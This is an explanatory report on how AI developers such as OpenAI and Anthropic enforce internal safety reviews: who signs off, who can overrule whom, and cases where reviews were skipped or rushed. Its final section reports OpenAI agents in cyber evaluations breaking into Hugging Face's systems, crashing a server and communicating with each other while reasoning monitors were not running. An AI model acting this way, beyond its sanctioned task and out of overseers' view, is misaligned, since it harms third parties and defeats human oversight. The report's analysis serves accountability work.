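# Enforcing internal safety-review commitments at AI developers

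## What is an internal safety review, and what does it take to enforce one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have promised in varying terms to check each new one for severe dangers before they train it further, use it inside the company or release it. This check is called an internal safety review. The company gathers the model's test results and safeguards, then decides whether the model may go to the next stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one of its two policies on the subject, covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

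Most of a review happens out of public view. The company writes the rules, runs the tests, interprets the results and publishes its own account of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several schemes for governing AI, rates accountability under the voluntary commitments as failing, partly because there is no forum where a developer must justify a safety decision. Enforcing a review means making the company keep to it even when doing so would hurt its business, for example because a competitor has just released a better model.

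### One model, from training to release

Larkfield, an invented developer, has nearly finished training a new model, L4. The company has a safety framework, which is a published policy that sets out which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set danger level. Twelve real companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The most common dangers in these policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

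Larkfield's testers first assess how much harm L4 could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. For biological weapons, this can involve a trial with people. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured how much access to the model helped novices and how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers who don't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities will make it look safer than it is, and users may later find better ways to draw them out. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

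The developer next compares the model with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in its safety framework, that trigger required safeguards. OpenAI sets one threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and a higher one where it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Automated tests can help OpenAI rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but they cannot establish that it has, so the company also draws on expert testers and outside evaluations before making what it calls a holistic judgment. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule the danger out. A reviewer under pressure could use the same discretion to decide that a model had not reached one.

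Safety thresholds can require safeguards well before a model's release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical cyberattack abilities. The company was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

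If L4 crosses the threshold for biological weapons, Larkfield must choose safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several common kinds. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, make the model unlearn it afterwards, run classifiers (smaller programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) or monitor users. Larkfield must also protect L4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's classifiers. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, Larkfield should not release the model or develop it further. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine include conditions for halting release and eight include conditions for halting development.

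The reviewers then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The most demanding form of that argument is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says the company is still working towards them. OpenAI's existing process requires a written justification for accepting the risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

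A review ends with sign-off, the recorded approval of a named person or body. Companies differ in who gives it; at OpenAI, an advisory group recommends and the company's leadership approves or rejects. One model may need several sign-offs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems before, or without, public release. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to ship. A review tied only to public release would not cover such a model, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment.

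If L4 passes again, Larkfield releases it with a system card, the public report in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The company under review writes the system card, which is all that most outsiders will ever see of the review.

### Where the promises came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), guarding unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety tests. METR introduced the idea of the safety framework in 2023. Anthropic's first version took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from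 that December, according to an OpenAI update (2025). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the same approach, in which developers fix risk thresholds in advance, attach specific safeguards to each, and are prepared to pause without them. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Laws followed from 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

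It is hard to establish how far companies kept their 2023 promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this would also score zero. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises, and better evidence of a design flaw that Wang and colleagues also point out: the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance.

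On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest safety commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties.

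### Four ways a review can fail

The simplest failure is that the review never happens. For example, Larkfield gives L4 to its own engineers without opening a review.

An incomplete review omits required tests, tests the wrong version of the model or takes less time than its own rules assume. For example, Larkfield tests the April version of L4 but releases the June version, which has had two more months of training. Even if everything in the review file is true, it describes a different model from the one on sale.

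A review is falsified if its record states something its author knows is untrue. For example, a Larkfield manager might write that outside biologists tested L4, despite knowing that they cancelled. The author's knowledge distinguishes a falsified review from an incomplete one. A test can also be missing because of an oversight, so an investigator who finds the gap still has to find out what the manager knew.

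A review can also fail even if the reviewers do everything properly. Larkfield's chief executive could release L4 after they refuse to sign off on it. Or the company could raise its threshold for biological weapons a week before L4 would cross it.

Rewriting a commitment is the hardest case to judge, because developers openly reserve the right to do it. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision, and the Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains why in public. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Some revision is necessary, since the people who wrote the first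 thresholds in 2023 were guessing about models that did not yet exist. But a developer that can change a rule alone, at any time, is bound by it only for as long as it chooses to be.

### The three parts of enforcement

An internal safety review can be enforced only if its decision binds the people who want to ship the model, someone can detect a breach, and those responsible for a breach face consequences.

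Enforcing a safety review takes penalties, detection and reviewers whose decisions are binding. Suppose Larkfield's reviewers refuse to approve L4 because its safeguards against biological misuse do not work. If breaches carry no penalty, the product team ships the model anyway. An auditor notices within a day, but the company only apologises, and the team learns that it can ignore a refusal. If the team would lose a year's pay for shipping without sign-off, but nobody can detect cheating, it gets sign-off by giving the reviewers results from an earlier and weaker version of L4. Nobody finds out, because only the team holds the logs. If the penalty stays and auditors can see the logs, but the framework treats the reviewers' refusal as advice, the chief executive can release L4 without breaking a rule, so the auditors have no breach to report.

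Real developers have gaps in all three places. On binding force, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework, and OpenAI's leadership may reject its safety advisers' recommendations. On detection, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of developers' compliance with their frameworks remain limited, in part because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even within a company, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may know little more than the public about whether the people running the framework follow it.

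A safeguard can also lapse for a long time while the policy formally stays in force. The public learned of one such lapse from Anthropic itself, which disclosed in August 2026 that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the gap at eleven months and 133 million chats. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 accord sets a penalty for a breach, though some statutes passed since 2025 do.

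Developers sometimes hold models back without being forced to by outsiders. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions were probably expensive, and they count against the view that internal review is only for show. They are weaker evidence about enforcement, which matters most when a company's leaders would rather release the model.

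### Compliance and adequacy

If Larkfield's framework required only a single multiple-choice biology quiz before release, Larkfield could give the quiz to the right version of L4, record the score honestly, obtain the sign-off and publish the result. It would then pass a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, but fail an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. Homewood and colleagues draw this distinction and confine themselves to compliance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to do both, by verifying what a company claims and judging its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

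A dispute over the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how different the questions of compliance and adequacy can be. Anthropic had to determine how close its models were to automating AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A compliance reviewer would ask whether Anthropic had made the determination its policy called for. Finding that it had would not settle whether the opinions of 16 employees can support such an important conclusion, which is a question of adequacy.

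The frameworks as a group do poorly on adequacy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against risk-management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also found a problem that bears more directly on enforcement, which is that many commitments are so vague that an outsider cannot determine whether the company has kept them. In the policies that METR quotes, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, and xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so even an auditor with access to all of xAI's files would struggle to find a breach.

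## Who signs off on a new model today, and who can overrule them?

When a company promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework, someone inside the company has to decide what is appropriate. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive. At Anthropic the chief executive shares the decision with one designated officer. Safety staff at both companies gather evidence and advise. The boards can intervene, but neither company normally needs board approval to release a model. Other developers publish so little about who decides that outsiders often cannot identify the person or body responsible.

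### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its decision process in the Preparedness Framework, last updated on 15 April 2025. Staff run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a capability threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how it could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

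The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives them and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster".

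GPT-5 went through this process in 2025. The advisory group read the Capabilities Report and concluded that one version, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the High threshold, according to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI's Preparedness team then compiled the Safeguards Report, and outside testers tried to break the safeguards.

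Everyone agreed in that case, but if the advisers had objected, the chief executive could still have released the model. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive can therefore overrule the advisers in good faith without breaking any rule.

The chief executive also has influence over the group before any model reaches it. OpenAI's leadership appoints members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who opposed a profitable release would need the person they had opposed to reappoint them. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but leadership decides on those too. The framework does leave one decision to the group, which is whether a model needs a review when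 this is unclear.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. There is a reasonable argument for some limit on the group's power, since it could block a model indefinitely by never finishing its work, without having to justify a refusal. But OpenAI could prevent that by giving the group a deadline, without letting leadership overrule a refusal the group had already delivered.

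OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also affect the committee's role. Under the framework, leadership can release a model without waiting for the committee, so the directors have to learn of a disagreement early enough to act on it.

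Employees who suspect a breach can report it under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. The company promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if the report proves true, but the framework does not commit it to telling the board or the public. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An employee who asked might therefore discover that leadership had overruled the group.

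The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 cover more than its 2025 framework. That framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but among models for internal use only, it covers just the agents that substantially advance the frontier. Who checks the new reviews is less clear. OpenAI says the determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. Under that wording, the group may review a decision, but nobody is required to bring it one, and outsiders cannot tell which decisions it sees.

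OpenAI is also replacing the framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring that came with it requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026.

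The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement covered the safeguards such a model needs, but it still linked to the 2025 framework for the threshold itself. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had only stated an expectation, but it judged its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update first.

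Two other OpenAI documents do not change this chain of approval. The company's September 2026 guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI's practices fit new laws, and OpenAI (2026) said when introducing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

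### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) assigns sign-off jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Experts on the staff first assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and deployment plans go ahead.

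Since the report needs approval from both the chief executive and the officer, the officer seems able to block a plan, which no adviser at OpenAI can do. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and it leaves open who appoints the officer and who can remove the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, requiring the officer's approval gives much less protection.

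The officer's duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a model can come out between two of them. It must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, either from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings or from automating research. Employees may already be using the internal model by then, and the next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to let them use it still looks reasonable. Anthropic itself determines whether a model meets either description, so it can release a new model without a separate analysis if it concludes that the model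 is not significantly more capable.

After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison, under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, decisions went to the board and the trust before the company moved forward. The current version requires only prompt notice after approval, so a decision can more easily take effect before a director has read about it.

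Anthropic requires both its board and its trust to approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic has good reason to single out this argument, because a company in a race can almost always make it. OpenAI does not require a board vote to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so, find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

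The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the phrase "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and is also one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. Larkfield's officer could describe competitors' models as background to the decision to release L4, and the report would not need to go to a vote.

Outside that case, the policy gives the trust no vote on a model. The trust's main power is choosing directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can elect and remove a majority of the board but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, the trust would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might well be released before it could replace them. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the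 company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026).

In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trustees. It says the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Their independence removes an obvious motive for approving a risky model but does not guarantee expertise in judging one. In a close reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) described the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concluded that the company's founders and employees, voting together, can overrule it.

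According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the same filing shows that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. One of the founders, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister and sits on the board's nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not give this committee a role in approving models, although the full board can presumably consult it.

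Anthropic's policy is more specific than OpenAI's about breaches. Staff can report a breach anonymously to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" tell the public about such a breach but does not have to. It commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

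Anthropic's chief executive and the officer need the board's approval to change the policy, and the board has to consult the trust. This is a stronger check than at OpenAI, where leadership can approve changes to its own rules. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index still urged Anthropic to reverse one revision that weakened its commitment to pause.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

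The Future of Life Institute also compared the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in late 2025. The companies may have revised their processes since then.

When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve a response plan. Google listed the DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples, joined by "and/or", which leaves open whether one council can approve a plan that another has rejected. The wording comes from version 2.0 of Google's framework, which the company had replaced with version 3.0 by September 2025. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework. The institute found no internal channel in the framework for reporting breaches, though Google committed to sharing information with government authorities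 about models that reach a threshold.

At Meta, a team assesses the risk that remains after testing and safeguards. Research and product teams review the assessment, joined "as needed" by a multidisciplinary group. A leadership team then approves the release, stops it or requires more tests. The institute could not determine who was on the leadership team, so an investigator looking into a bad decision would first have to find out who made it.

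xAI, now part of SpaceX, had the least defined process of the three. It assigned risk owners to deal with particular dangers, but its framework did not explain how the company reached a decision to deploy, and it identified no body to oversee one. The framework also allowed for the possibility that a model's expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A bad test result therefore did not have to stop a release. Employees could take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

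Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft's framework mentioned a role similar to a chief risk officer but did not describe it in detail. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 weighted criteria for good risk management and scored twelve companies against them, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. They scored only what the companies had written down, so a company that ignored its own framework could still score well.

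Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. On risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, the median was 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best existing practices would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest it may exist because companies can copy governance from older industries, while researchers are still inventing some of the methods for analysing AI risk. If so, the newness of the field does little to excuse weak governance.

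The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%.

Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. An internal auditor checks whether managers follow the company's procedures and reports the findings to the board. Without one, directors rely largely on the managers they are supposed to oversee. The European Union's code of practice calls for someone in this role, and for a separate committee or independent body to oversee risk management. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of audit in the Meta and xAI frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic provided for audits, but mainly of their security controls. A security audit can show whether a thief could copy L4's weights, but it would not reveal that Larkfield's chief executive had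 released L4 over the objections of the company's advisers.

The scores are now partly out of date, especially for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The rewrite introduced the Risk Reports and required the board and the trust to approve any that rely on marginal risk. OpenAI has added reviews at each stage of a model's life, but its published framework still lets the chief executive overrule the advisory group.

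### Who can say no

The table covers the five developers whose frameworks at least partly describe how they make deployment decisions. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe those companies' documents as of late 2025.

| Developer | Who can refuse a release? | Who can override the refusal? | Who can reverse an approval? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise against release. | The chief executive can overrule the advisory group, and the board can overrule the chief executive. | The board | OpenAI, April 2025 |
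| Anthropic | The chief executive or, apparently, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trust can also refuse if marginal risk plays a major role. | The policy has no rule for a split between the chief executive and the officer. | The policy names no one. The trust can replace a majority of the directors. | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of three councils | Not specified | Not specified | Future of Life Institute |
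| Meta | A leadership team with no published membership | Not specified | Not specified | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | No oversight body identified | Future of Life Institute |

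## When have safety reviews been skipped, rushed or misreported?

Most of the documented cases concern OpenAI, possibly because there is more evidence about it than about its rivals. Many of its former staff have talked to journalists, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, put several of its executives under oath in 2026. Some facts are established because a company has confirmed or published them, while others rest on sworn testimony or on press reports, whose sources are often anonymous or second-hand. When a company disputes a breach, it usually disputes what its rule required rather than what it did.

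### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and its early investor Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review AI systems before release. That year Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and without telling the users, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. Madhyamam's article summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

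Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the test in India had not involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. The test is therefore confirmed, but the claims that it skipped the required review by the safety board and that OpenAI advised against this are only reported.

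Microsoft ran the test, so OpenAI's share of the blame depends on what its leaders knew, and accounts differ. According to Madhyamam, nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, faults Altman for failing to tell the board, which implies that he knew about the test.

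Hagey also describes a misreported review. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. In Farrow's similar account, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features. The two accounts may draw on the same few people, so Farrow's adds less support than an independent one would.

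This case has been reported but not proven. It would come closest to a falsified review only if Altman knew his statement was untrue, and even then he made it to the directors rather than in the review's record. A director who believed him would still have thought that two unapproved features had passed review.

Farrow and Marantz themselves describe the memos behind their investigation as an accumulation of "alleged" deceptions, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court in May 2026 about former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked the lawyer to point him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations, Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

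### The model that Altman said could skip review

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence of an attempt to avoid a review. In a video deposition played at the same trial, she testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared one new model to bypass OpenAI's deployment safety board, which checked new models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

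Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure that the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory's summary of The Verge's report on the deposition. If she is right, the review took place despite the attempt to skip it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. If he and Murati meant the same model, her testimony contradicts his claim that there was no review.

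Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage OpenAI. But she spoke under oath, and she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Her testimony is clearer evidence of a mismatch between two men's accounts than of a lie. Altman could have misunderstood his lawyers, although Murati did not think so. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's turn from charity to profit, so the verdict does not show whether the jurors believed her.

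### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in place by the spring of 2024, required tests for catastrophic risks before release. The company's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before the testing began. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to fit the new tests into a single week, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The Post's findings appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

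A company spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the team had completed all the tests, though on a compressed timeline, and called the approach "just not the best way to do it".

Critics and a representative of the responsible team both describe a rush, so that claim is well supported. Whether the review was incomplete is disputed. If every required test took place, the review could be incomplete only because the rules assumed more than a week for testing, and nobody quoted in the article identifies a minimum. The party suggests that managers expected the tests to end in approval, but it is limited evidence beyond that, because a company can cancel a party it has planned. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's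 safety reports until he resigned in 2026, made a similar complaint about pace. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group also alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, a California law that had taken effect in January.

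OpenAI argued that the framework did not require those safeguards, and did not claim to have put them in place. In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

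This defence depends on a reading of the rule and a measurement of the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

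OpenAI completed a review, and nobody has shown that its record contained a false statement. If the critics are right about the wording, the failure was that OpenAI changed its commitment by reinterpreting it. The company published its interpretation in the same document as the model's test results. Readers could not have known beforehand from the framework alone that OpenAI would treat autonomy as a condition. Whether OpenAI breached its commitment remains disputed, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

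### The decisions before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran this model with reduced safeguards.

Several people at the company had seen signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, assembled the sequence from the company's technical report, a conference talk by its researchers and press coverage:

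- In May an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other. The team did not understand the significance at the time.
- On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.
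- OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It later acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, about a week after the attack. It announced this on 21 July.

These decisions are established, mostly by disclosures from OpenAI and its researchers. Not For Private Gain concludes that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. That conclusion relies more on hindsight for May, when the messages puzzled the people who found them, than for 7 July, when the company had connected the evaluation to suspicious activity and had just repaired a server that the agents had crashed.

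Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's retrospective tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protections and was not using them in the tests. Testers have a good reason to remove a model's refusals, because they want to measure the most it can do. That reason does not apply to leaving out monitors, which can read a model's reasoning without making it less capable.

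It is harder to say which commitment OpenAI broke. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a High model heavily in internal research, and OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6, the newest public model involved, as High. It is not publicly known whether a formal safety review covered these evaluations. If one did but assumed that monitors were running, it was incomplete. Not For Private Gain also could not determine whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

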